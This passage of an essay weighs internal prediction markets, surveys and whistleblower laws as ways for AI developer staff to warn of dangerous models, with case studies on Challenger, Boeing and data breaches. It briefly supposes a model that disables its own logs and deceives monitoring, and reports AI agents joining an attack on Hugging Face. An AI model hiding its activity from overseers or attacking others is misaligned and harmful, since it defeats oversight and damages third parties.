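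A market on serious AI incidents would give traders very little practice, because such incidents should be rare. Traders would also have to estimate small probabilities, and at both Google and Koch, events priced below 20% happened a little more often than the prices implied. A developer could give its staff more practice by adding contracts that settle quickly, such as one on whether outside testers will get past a model's safeguards within two weeks.

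### Sales, deadlines and one case of toxicology

Managers learned bad news from some of these markets. For six quarters in a row, Google set a goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project and failed to meet it. Employees had bet heavily against the hire. At a company-wide meeting, an executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google then changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it was looking for, and made the hire that quarter. Ford dropped plans for an in-car vacuum cleaner and a bicycle carrier after employees bet against them.

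None of the markets in these studies was about whether a product would hurt anyone. Microsoft's market on bug counts and Google's contract on the sound quality of its calls covered product faults, but hardly dangerous ones. The closest example is a market at the drug maker Eli Lilly, where about fifty employees traded on six drugs in development. According to Abramowicz and Henderson, it combined toxicology data, trial results and marketing data better than any of the company's existing methods, and correctly predicted the three most successful drugs.

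Eli Lilly could learn about toxicity from a market on whether a drug would succeed, because a toxic drug usually fails. A dangerous AI model might sell very well, so its developer would have to ask about the danger itself. That question is difficult to word, because if the company decides which incidents are "reportable", it also decides who wins the bet.

Abramowicz and Henderson propose that a company promise to investigate a random sample of the figures in its published accounts, say a tenth, and let employees bet on what the investigators would find. The main market would pay out according to the price in a smaller market held just before the sample was drawn, so employees could make money even on figures that were not chosen. A developer could do the same with the claims in its safety reports and have outsiders check them. An engineer who knew that a claim was false could then profit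 without waiting for an accident, or even for an investigation of that claim.

Some questions have outcomes that nobody could check, even in principle. Chen and Pennock give the example of human extinction. For such questions they describe peer prediction, which pays each person according to how their answer compares with other people's. Under certain conditions, each person does best by answering honestly if everyone else does too. That is a weak basis for a market in which a whole team might share the same reassuring assumption.

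### Why companies gave up

More than a hundred companies had tried internal markets by 2009, according to Koleman Strumpf, who edited The Journal of Prediction Markets' *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009). Most seem to have stopped. When an economist wrote that corporate markets "work well", Hanson replied that it depended on what one meant by working, since the companies in the study had discontinued them (Information Transfer Economics, 2015). The forecaster mwstory also writes, in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, that the few organisations to try such projects have mostly abandoned them. Google is a partial exception. It had started a new internal market by the end of 2021, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), though that doesn't mean staff at Google DeepMind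 can bet on the dangers of a model.

The most worrying explanation for companies closing their internal markets is that the markets worked. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that most readers would recognise, although the researchers weren't free to name it. Outsiders can't check these anecdotes, but they come from researchers with unusually good access and describe almost exactly what one would fear at an AI developer.

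Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest several reasons executives may not want internal markets. An executive who expects a project to disappoint may prefer that nobody measure it too precisely beforehand. Executives may also already know about a problem, in which case the market mainly reveals it to others. A price that points to the failure of an important project may also be inside information, which would force the company either to restrict its employees' share trading or to tell shareholders early. Google avoided this problem by running no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A listed developer that did the same might leave out its most important model.

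Hanson attributes much of the resistance to these markets to managers who want room to fudge. In his slides on Microsoft, he argues that people give early completion dates because bosses take them as a sign of ability. A market that forecasts the real date removes that advantage. Overcoming Bias' *Heads In The Sand* quotes a newspaper report of his broader view that accurate forecasts make managers accountable in ways many don't want.

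Middle managers have another reason to object, because part of their job is deciding what their superiors hear. Hanson found that front-line employees and top managers were keener on prediction markets than middle managers were.

Even proposing a market can look bad. Overcoming Bias' *Fail Faster* explains that where few companies use markets, a manager who suggests one for a project seems to be admitting that the project's staff don't tell the truth. If most companies used them, a manager who refused would look suspicious. This is an argument for requiring markets at every developer at once, so that no company has to go first. Abramowicz and Henderson thought that the Securities and Exchange Commission might require markets on companies' finances once such markets had proved reliable, though they haven't had much chance to do so.

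Hanson also admits more mundane explanations: some trials attracted too few traders or offered them too little, and others were only slightly more accurate than what the company already had. Somebody also has to use the forecasts. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a trial market that a start-up called Crowdcast ran for a maker of household lubricant. The market beat the official forecasts on every measure, but the head of sales, who had been at the company for twenty years, ignored the results, and Crowdcast lost the contract.

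If the four markets shut down for mundane reasons, a safety market might do better than a sales market, since an early warning about a dangerous model could be worth far more than a slightly better forecast. But it would do worse if executives close markets to avoid embarrassment. The shutdowns suggest that a developer shouldn't let its senior managers close a safety market at will.

### Who can see who traded

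Strumpf argues that front-line staff can be frank without fear of reprisal "so long as trading is anonymous". Anonymity is hard to arrange in practice. Overcoming Bias' *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* describes a market at Xanadu in which 18 people took part and the company posted everyone's stakes on the wall of the main common room. The first bet was about cold fusion, so staff had little to fear, but betting against the company's own product would have been riskier.

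Google's market was far larger, but its records were detailed enough for researchers to link each trade to the trader's job, projects, friends and desk location. Google could presumably have done the same, so hiding traders' names from colleagues would not have protected them from the company.

In a small team, even deleting traders' names may not keep them anonymous. If five people see a bad test result in the morning and the price of an incident contract jumps that afternoon, their manager has only five people to suspect. Prizes also weaken anonymity, because whoever pays them learns who won, and a list of the best traders identifies them.

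A developer could have an outside firm run the market, hold the records and pay the winners. It could also collect trades for a week before changing the price. Hanson mentions mechanisms that hide the current price from traders, which would keep managers below the top level from watching it. Each of these steps has some drawback. For instance, a weekly price is slower to reflect new information, and traders can't learn from a price they can't see. Abramowicz and Henderson also suggest that a company could deter manipulation by threatening to punish whoever attempts it, but this conflicts with anonymity because the company would have to know who traded to carry out the threat.

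### Asking them instead

An anonymous survey would be cheaper than an internal market. Before each release, an outside firm could ask everyone who had worked on a model how likely it was to cause a serious incident, and why. The survey would need no stakes, prizes or trading instructions.

Staff can explain their concerns in a survey, which is a real advantage over a market. The chief executive can't learn from a price of 20% that the model switches off its logs, but could learn it from one sentence in a survey response.

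Averages, however, hide knowledge that few people have. Suppose 1,000 employees answer a survey, and the five who saw the bad test say 70% while everyone else says 5%. The average is 5.3%. In a market, those five could push the price to 70% by themselves if nobody bet against them. With b at $100,000, this would cost them about $115,000, or $23,000 each, which is one more reason for the company to supply the stakes. But anyone who looked at the individual survey answers would quickly spot the five.

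Surveys also give people no reason to think hard or to be honest. Hanson objects that people can lie on forms, and the same is true of surveys, although a worried, anonymous engineer has little reason to lie. The company could pay each person for accuracy with the single-forecaster formula. But paying 1,000 people separately could cost a thousand times as much as paying one, whereas Hanson's market costs no more for a group than for an individual. The company would also have to track who gave which answer, so the survey would lose much of its anonymity.

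The survey looks like the better choice for a specific danger known to a handful of people, because it collects their reasons and doesn't depend on their being willing to bet. A market is better suited to questions on which many employees each know a little, such as whether the safety tests will be finished by the release date. It also stays open between surveys. If a bad result arrives three weeks before release and the last survey was a month ago, only the market can reflect it in time.

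### AI systems as traders

A program can trade under Hanson's formula as easily as a person can. A developer could let an AI system read every test report and bug log and trade on what it found. The system would have no career to protect and wouldn't get bored, so low participation would no longer be a problem. But it could learn only from written records, so it would miss a worry that an engineer had kept quiet about. If the developer used one of its own models, that model might have the same fault that the market was supposed to expose.

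An AI trader would also make human warnings less profitable. Suppose it reads the test reports and moves the incident contract from 5% to 15% before anyone else trades. An engineer whose private knowledge justifies 20% can then expect to gain only about $900, instead of $14,000. The company has paid the AI system for information already in its own files, and has left little for the one person who could add to it. To restore the engineer's reward, the company would have to make b about fifteen times larger, which would raise its maximum loss on the contract from $300,000 to more than $4.5 million.

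## The view that concerns should be reported, not traded

In either kind of market, an engineer has to turn a worry into a trade, and someone else has to guess from the price what the worry is. Reporting the danger directly avoids both steps.

A short report about the model that switches off its logs can list the prompts that trigger the behaviour, include the test records and propose a fix, such as removing the model's permission to change its logs. The recipient can try the prompts the same day.

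A single person with evidence of a danger can report it without a buyer or a seller, even if the danger would cost shareholders nothing and nobody has written a contract on it. That person can also choose who hears the details, which matters if those details would help an attacker.

Traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas anyone can send in a false or trivial complaint. That hardly matters for the logs, which the recipient can check, but it matters more for a judgement such as "this model has a 20% chance of causing a serious incident", which nobody can check quickly. An official who receives fifty such judgements has no obvious way to rank them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing California's AI law, includes the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how well the law works.

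The argument for reporting also assumes that the recipient will act and that the engineer can bear the consequences of speaking, but as of the end of 2026 the law guarantees neither.

### What California protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the state's main protection for employees who report concerns. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law bars them from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers and from writing contracts that prevent such a report.

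A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The team that tested the logs would qualify, but a product engineer who found the same behaviour by chance probably wouldn't. A contractor wouldn't qualify either, because legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

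The employee can report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. Journalists and outside safety evaluators are not on the list.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

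- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of shares does not count towards SB 53's $1 billion threshold. A scandal that wiped $100 billion off a developer's market value without hurting anyone therefore wouldn't qualify, although it would show up in the share price. A danger to people unconnected with the developer might qualify without affecting the share price.

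It is doubtful that the logs would qualify. A model that hides its activity may be evading its user's control, but the engineer would still need reason to believe that deaths or damage on that scale could follow. The company might not have to report the finding as a critical safety incident either, because the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring but excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

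The engineer may do better by reporting that the company has broken SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and no frontier developer may make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If the framework promises that the company will fix any monitoring failure before a release, a manager who keeps the release date without fixing one is breaking the law, and the engineer can report that without predicting 50 casualties. Even a product engineer could report it, because SB 53 leaves in place an older California law that protects any employee who reports a violation.

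This route depends on what the company chose to promise, however. A developer that keeps its framework vague gives its staff little to report.

### From the engineer to the board

Developers above the revenue threshold must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least quarterly, except for any officer or director accused in the report. This solves part of the problem that internal markets are meant to solve, because middle managers can't keep a report from the board forever. But a company that did only the minimum could release the model and show the board a report about the logs two months later.

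An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and must show that the report more likely than not contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can intervene before the trial and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from speaking up. If the company loses, it may have to pay the employee's legal fees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credited the law for its secure internal channel and for making companies remind staff of their rights.

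SB 53 does less to reduce the danger itself. The Attorney General may pass a report on to the governor, the legislature or federal officials, but the law gives no one the power to delay a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, so the maximum is about a millionth of the company's value.

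The public may hear nothing about employees' reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General's first annual summary, with anonymised totals, isn't due until 2027, and until then outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used the reporting channel.

They learned most of what they know about failures at OpenAI in 2026 in other ways. In July, about 700 of its AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reported that a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The details came from OpenAI and outside investigators. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted a tougher one.

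*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish. Although anyone could notice that the assessments were missing, only an insider could have said what they would have contained.

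### New York, Brussels and Washington

Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have followed California with similar frameworks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It largely leaves the protection of developers' staff to the state's general labour law.

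New York's law is broader than California's. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal and could cause far fewer than 50 casualties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) identifies New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking. An engineer who reports a worry about logs might therefore be better protected in a Manhattan office than at the company's San Francisco headquarters.

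The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many EU laws that they learn about through work. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Its secure inbox lets people answer follow-up questions while remaining anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Officials can therefore ask questions they could not ask a seller of shares, such as which prompts switch off the logs.

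Users of the AI Act whistleblower tool were due to gain legal protection against retaliation only from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). For the tool's first eight months, they had to rely mainly on not being identified.

A report through the tool has to concern a breach of the AI Act. A developer that knew of a serious danger and ignored it might well be in breach, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may have more power to respond than California's Attorney General, since the Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to withdraw a model from the European market and to fine a provider that refuses. However, the directive is unlikely to protect the job of an engineer whose employer is in San Francisco.

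No federal whistleblower law in the United States specifically covers AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 to fill this gap. Like New York's law, it would cover substantial and specific dangers even if no one had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such protections, point out that federal employees have had this standard for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Someone who suffered retaliation could win back their job and receive double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill.

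The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, although 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The whistleblower amendment still depended on that bill, which Congress had not finished by 12 November. Democrats were then still fighting over a part of it that concerned weapons technology and Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

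### Paying people to report

People may trade on bad news partly to make money, but they can also earn money lawfully by reporting it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under a programme that Congress created in 2010. If someone's information leads to a case with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. If it collected $50 million, the award would be $5 million to $15 million. People can report anonymously through a lawyer, but they must identify themselves to the SEC before it pays them.

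An SEC whistleblower award could exceed the $880,000 that the average Anthropic employee would lose if a report lowered the share price by 2%. For that to happen, the SEC would have to collect more than $2.9 million if it paid the whistleblower 30%, or more than $8.8 million if it paid 10%.

But the SEC pays only for reports of securities law violations. A developer might have broken that law if it told investors its model had passed every test when it had failed one. It would be much harder to accuse a developer that said nothing specific about the tests and warned in general terms that its products might cause harm. What a company must tell investors also depends on what they would consider important, so if a danger threatens only third parties, investors may have no claim that the company misled them. The award programme therefore tends to miss the same dangers that a share price misses.

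Lying to investors is illegal whether or not a company's shares trade on an exchange, so an engineer at a private company such as OpenAI could also qualify for an SEC whistleblower award. The money comes late, however, because the SEC must first win the case and collect the penalty. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays" in the programme.

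In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before speaking to federal regulators. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports in this way. The complaint did not concern a dangerous model.

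A state could pay employees directly for safety reports. But if California paid 30% of the largest penalty under SB 53, the employee would get $300,000, about a third of what the average Anthropic employee would lose if the company's value fell 2%. To offer more, the state would have to raise the penalties or find the money elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that financial rewards lead more employees to report fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that companies did not disclose themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American health care, and people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

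Health-care fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to recognise, since a billing clerk can see a false bill, but the gap is large enough that money probably explains some of it. Money might not work as well for AI safety, because a false bill breaks the law and somebody can add up what it cost, which is hard to do for a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### What silence is worth

A developer can use shares to discourage departing employees from criticising it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its terms.

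That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and protect staff who went public after other channels had failed. A California State Assembly analysis quotes the letter's statement that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

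Under SB 53, a developer in California can no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. But the law requires an anonymous reporting channel only inside the company, and it doesn't protect someone who warns the public.

Even if no company could take back shares from its critics, staff would still lose money when a warning lowered the share price. Stock options make the effect stronger. On its last day, an option to buy a share at $80 is worth $5 if the share trades at $85, but it is worth nothing if bad news has pushed the price down about 6%, to $80.

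Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, examined whether companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing. They found that companies granted more options to ordinary employees while misreporting their accounts. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to be accused by whistleblowers.

This pattern is what one would expect if equity discourages employees from reporting concerns, but it does not prove that the options kept anyone quiet. A company with inflated accounts may also have an inflated share price, which makes options an attractive way to pay people. Employees who hold many options may also believe in the company and notice fewer problems. The possibility that equity discourages reports matters for frontier developers because they pay their staff unusually large amounts of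 it.

Letting employees sell shares on a fixed schedule would reduce the money they could lose by raising concerns. Someone who had sold nine-tenths of their shares would lose only a tenth as much if the price fell. The sales themselves would reveal nothing about safety. At Anthropic, restrictions on sales after the listing still rule this out for most shares.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

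Losing a job can matter more than a fall in the share price. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could identify as having exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

AI staff have made similar accusations. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

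In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but they deny going beyond what their jobs required. Another of the researchers, Mikita Balesni, says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

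The commentary comes from people who help AI whistleblowers, and outsiders can't tell which side is right. Staff at other developers may still learn from it that SB 53 doesn't list outside evaluators among those to whom an employee may safely report a safety concern, even though evaluators are among the people best able to understand one.

### Whether a trade hides a person better

People who favour markets can reply that everyone in these stories was identifiable. An engineer who sold shares or bought put options would leave no letter for a manager to find. The employer can't normally look at an employee's brokerage account, and colleagues wouldn't see the trade.

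The comparison is a little unfair, because people can also report anonymously through the internal channels that SB 53 requires, through the European tool, or through a lawyer who writes to the SEC. But an anonymous report can still identify its author if only a few people saw the test it describes, just as a sudden price move can identify a trader in an internal market. The company also learns that somebody talked when a regulator asks about the test, whereas it may never suspect that anyone traded on the result.

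Anonymity is an advantage of trading, but it depends on the trade carrying little information. Someone who sells a few thousand shares among hundreds of millions is well hidden, but outsiders won't notice the warning either. To move the price enough for them to notice, staff would have to trade heavily, perhaps just before an accident. Investigators look for that pattern, and brokers can tell them who sold.

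An employee who is found to have reported a concern may be protected by SB 53 or New York's labour law, while one who is found to have traded on it has no comparable protection and may have broken the law. If discovery would do five times as much harm to a trader as to someone who reports, trading is safer only if the trader is less than a fifth as likely to be discovered.

An engineer who reports anonymously can also limit the risk by holding back details. The first message might say only that the company should test whether a certain model can disable its logs. If the company runs the test, nobody has to hand over the original records. If it refuses, the engineer can decide whether to reveal more. Tipping off an investor instead would give the information to someone with a reason to publicise it, but would create legal problems of its own.

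The market side's reply is more convincing for people the statutes don't cover. A contractor in California who notices the problem with the logs isn't protected as a covered employee under SB 53, and might reasonably prefer a trade that nobody connects with the job. However, contractors are less likely than employees to own the developer's shares, so they would need to sell short or buy put options. They could do neither if the developer were OpenAI, whose shares don't trade publicly.

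## Whether share prices move before accidents or only after them

An engineer's trade can warn other people only if it moves the price before the accident. The best-known evidence on whether this happens comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986. The company whose shares fell most that day turned out to have made the part that failed, and James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* presents this as a success for markets. But the economists who studied the case found no signs of trouble in the company's share price before the explosion.

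### Morton Thiokol's shares on the day of the explosion

Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, followed the listed shares of the shuttle's four main contractors through the day.

| | Morton Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Booster rockets | Ground support | External fuel tank | Shuttle and main engines |
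| Share of sales from NASA | 18.23% | 8.53% | 10.95% | 11.86% |
| Price change, 11:30 a.m. to 12:36 p.m. | −6.0% | −4.8% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| Price change over the day | −11.86% | −2.14% | −3.25% | −2.48% |

The shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m., and the news crossed the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. By 11:52, so many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. The other three companies' shares kept trading, fell sharply and then recovered much of the loss. Thiokol's shares continued to fall after trading resumed. They fell that day by more than six times the standard deviation of their daily returns, and traders exchanged 1.74 million of them, compared with about 100,000 on a normal day.

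The next morning's New York Times reported that there were no ideas yet about the cause. Two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings, lost their resilience in the cold. A presidential commission formally blamed Thiokol's seals in June, more than four months after the crash.

The size of the fall also looks about right. Thiokol lost some $200 million of market value that day, and Maloney and Mulherin later estimated that the accident cost the company about $207 million: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, about $40 million of profit given up on repair work, and about $150 million of profit on a contract for which it stopped bidding. That total is uncertain, because the last two figures assume a 10% profit margin and the largest also assumes that Thiokol would have won the contract.

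Thiokol's share price took longer to stand out than the popular story suggests. When trading in Thiokol resumed at 12:36 p.m., its shares were down 6%, while Martin Marietta's were down 8%. Anyone comparing prices then would have blamed Martin Marietta, which made the fuel tank, and the next day's New York Times also suspected a fuel leak. By 1 p.m., Thiokol's loss was the largest. The claim that traders identified the culprit within minutes therefore depends on the trading halt, which did show a rush to sell Thiokol in particular.

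### Whether Thiokol simply had more to lose

In *Crowds and market caps*, Quiggin suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the shuttle would be grounded for a long time whatever the cause, which would hurt a specialist rocket builder more than three big, diversified companies. Quiggin said he hadn't read the study, which does address this point.

The other three contractors got an average of 10.4% of their sales from NASA, and their shares fell by an average of 2.6%. Thiokol got 18.2% of its sales from NASA. If the falls had been proportional to each company's dependence on the agency, Thiokol's would have been

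2.6% × 18.2 / 10.4 ≈ 4.5%

which agrees with Maloney and Mulherin's own estimate. The actual fall was about seven percentage points larger. For dependence to account for all of it, a dollar of NASA sales would have to have been worth about 2.6 times as much to Thiokol's shareholders as to the others'. That isn't impossible, since sales are only a rough guide to profits, but it is a lot to assume.

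Quiggin's point weakens the popular version of the story. Thiokol depended on the shuttle, so it would have been the biggest loser even if traders had not suspected the boosters. The fact that its shares fell furthest therefore proves very little, and the evidence that traders did suspect the boosters is the extra seven points.

Traders may have suspected the boosters without any inside information. A commenter on Quiggin's post argued that the boosters were a good guess from the start, and the Chicago Sun-Times carried speculation about them the next morning. Someone who knew a little about rockets could have watched the launch and sold Thiokol shares. That would be a quick and intelligent use of public information, which requires only semi-strong market efficiency.

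### What the engineers knew beforehand

NASA had been concerned about the seals since 1982. In July 1985 a NASA analyst warned that they had given trouble on earlier flights, especially in cold weather. In October Thiokol asked for help with the problem at a meeting of the Society of Automotive Engineers. On the morning of the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended postponing it because of the cold.

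Maloney and Mulherin found no sign that this knowledge had affected trading in Thiokol's shares before the accident. On the days of earlier shuttle launches, when a worried engineer would have had the most reason to sell, they found no unusual trading volume, price movement or short selling. On the day of the disaster, nobody sold the shares short before the launch, and the price had risen slightly since the market opened.

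The search for insiders who traded after the explosion also found none. Public records show no trades by Thiokol's insiders that day, and the nearest sale was of 5,000 shares by a divisional officer four weeks later. Engineers and junior managers didn't have to report their trades, so some of them may have sold. Even if every share sold between the explosion and the halt came from someone who knew about the seals, those sellers avoided only about $114,000 in losses in total. Someone who knew that the other three companies were blameless could have bought their shares as they fell, but would have made just 0.5% by the close, on a day when the Dow Jones index rose 1.1%. Maloney and Mulherin conclude that they can't identify who brought the information to the market.

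An engineer could have made more by selling before the launch, though the bet was worse than it looks in hindsight. Anyone who sold 10,000 borrowed shares at $37.25 that morning would have been up $42,500 by the close. But the seals were a problem in cold weather, which is unusual in Florida, so even someone who knew all about them might have expected most launches to succeed. An engineer who saw a 5% chance of disaster would have expected to gain about $2,100, before fees.

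The effect on the price would also have been small. A 5% chance of a 12% loss would justify a price drop of 0.6%, about a third of the standard deviation of Thiokol's daily returns (1.86%). For the price to fall by two standard deviations, traders would have had to put the chance of disaster at about 31%.

### Boeing between the two crashes

Boeing's staff had a much stronger warning before the second crash of a 737 MAX airliner, because one had already crashed. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how, in both crashes, a single faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly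 pushed the plane's nose down.

People inside Boeing had worried about the 737 MAX for years. In 2012, early in the plane's development, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that such a delay could be catastrophic, according to Fortune (2020). Boeing later released internal messages in which one employee described the plane as "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Fortune (2020) dates that message to 2016, while Vice's *‘Designed by Clowns’* dates it to April 2017. Two other employees wrote that they wouldn't put their families on a MAX, according to Local 10's *Chat logs, emails show cavalier attitude by Boeing employees* (2020).

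The messages would have been less useful to a trader than they sound, because an employee can despise a project without knowing which part of it will fail. Many of them concerned the simulators for training pilots, and Good Morning America reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had decided that the messages pointed to no new safety risks.

After the first crash, Boeing's knowledge became much more specific. In November 2018 its internal Safety Review Board considered what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. The board found that pilots would have a lot to do and perhaps very little time to save the plane, and it called this an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing, according to Cooley PubCo (2022). For almost four months, Boeing had this hidden concern about a plane that was carrying passengers every day. The SEC (2022) later charged that Boeing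 and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew about the issue and still gave the public misleading assurances. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the charges, and Muilenburg $1 million.

Boeing's shares reached a record $440.62 on 1 March 2019, according to Fortune (2020). On the Friday before the second crash they stood at $422.54, up more than 30% since the start of the year. IG's *Boeing's shares plunge 9% after Ethiopian Airlines' plane crash* attributes the gain to optimism about US-China trade talks, Boeing's record cash pile and its first year of $100 billion in sales.

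The shares had dipped twice earlier. In November they fell on 11 trading days in a row, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Boeing Stock Retreats from Call-Heavy Strike After 737 Crash* (2019). The board made its finding that month, but the Lion Air crash had just happened and was public knowledge, and the whole stock market dropped sharply in December. The 4% slip in the week before the second crash can't have been foresight, since nobody knew that the Ethiopian flight would go down.

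On the Monday after the second MAX crash, Boeing's shares fell by more than 13% at one point and closed 5.3% lower, The Columbian reported. They fell again on Tuesday, when the European Union and India suspended MAX flights. It was the shares' biggest two-day drop in almost a decade, according to Jasper and Johnsson (2019). By January 2020 they were 25% below their record high.

A quarter of the company's value was at stake, so a ten-point rise in the chance of a second crash should have lowered the share price by about 2.5%. Nobody would have noticed that in a share that rose 30% in ten weeks, so some informed employees may have sold without visibly affecting the price. Others may have seen no reason to sell. The FAA and Boeing had told pilots what to do if the problem recurred, and people who knew of the board's finding may have expected the company to fix the software in time. In either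 case, the rising share price would have reassured a passenger who was watching it for signs of danger.

### Put options before data breaches

Traders seem to learn of some kinds of bad news early. Mitts and Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, looked at put options in the months before companies announced data breaches. They measured trading volume and open interest, which is the number of contracts outstanding.

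Mitts and Talley began with 4,580 data breaches that the Identity Theft Resource Center recorded from 2010 to 2015. They could match only 145 to listed companies. After dropping companies with too little options trading or too few comparable firms in the same industry, they had 46 cases for a study of the two months before the announcement and 51 for a study of a longer period. They compared each breached company with companies in the same narrow industry that had similar market value, assets, income and liabilities, using more than 3,000 control observations.

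In the last two months before the announcement, a typical breached company had 1.4 to 2.1 times as many puts outstanding as a similar company, depending on how Mitts and Talley matched the companies. Its trading volume was 1.7 to 3.6 times as high, although the volume estimates from the crudest matching could be due to chance.

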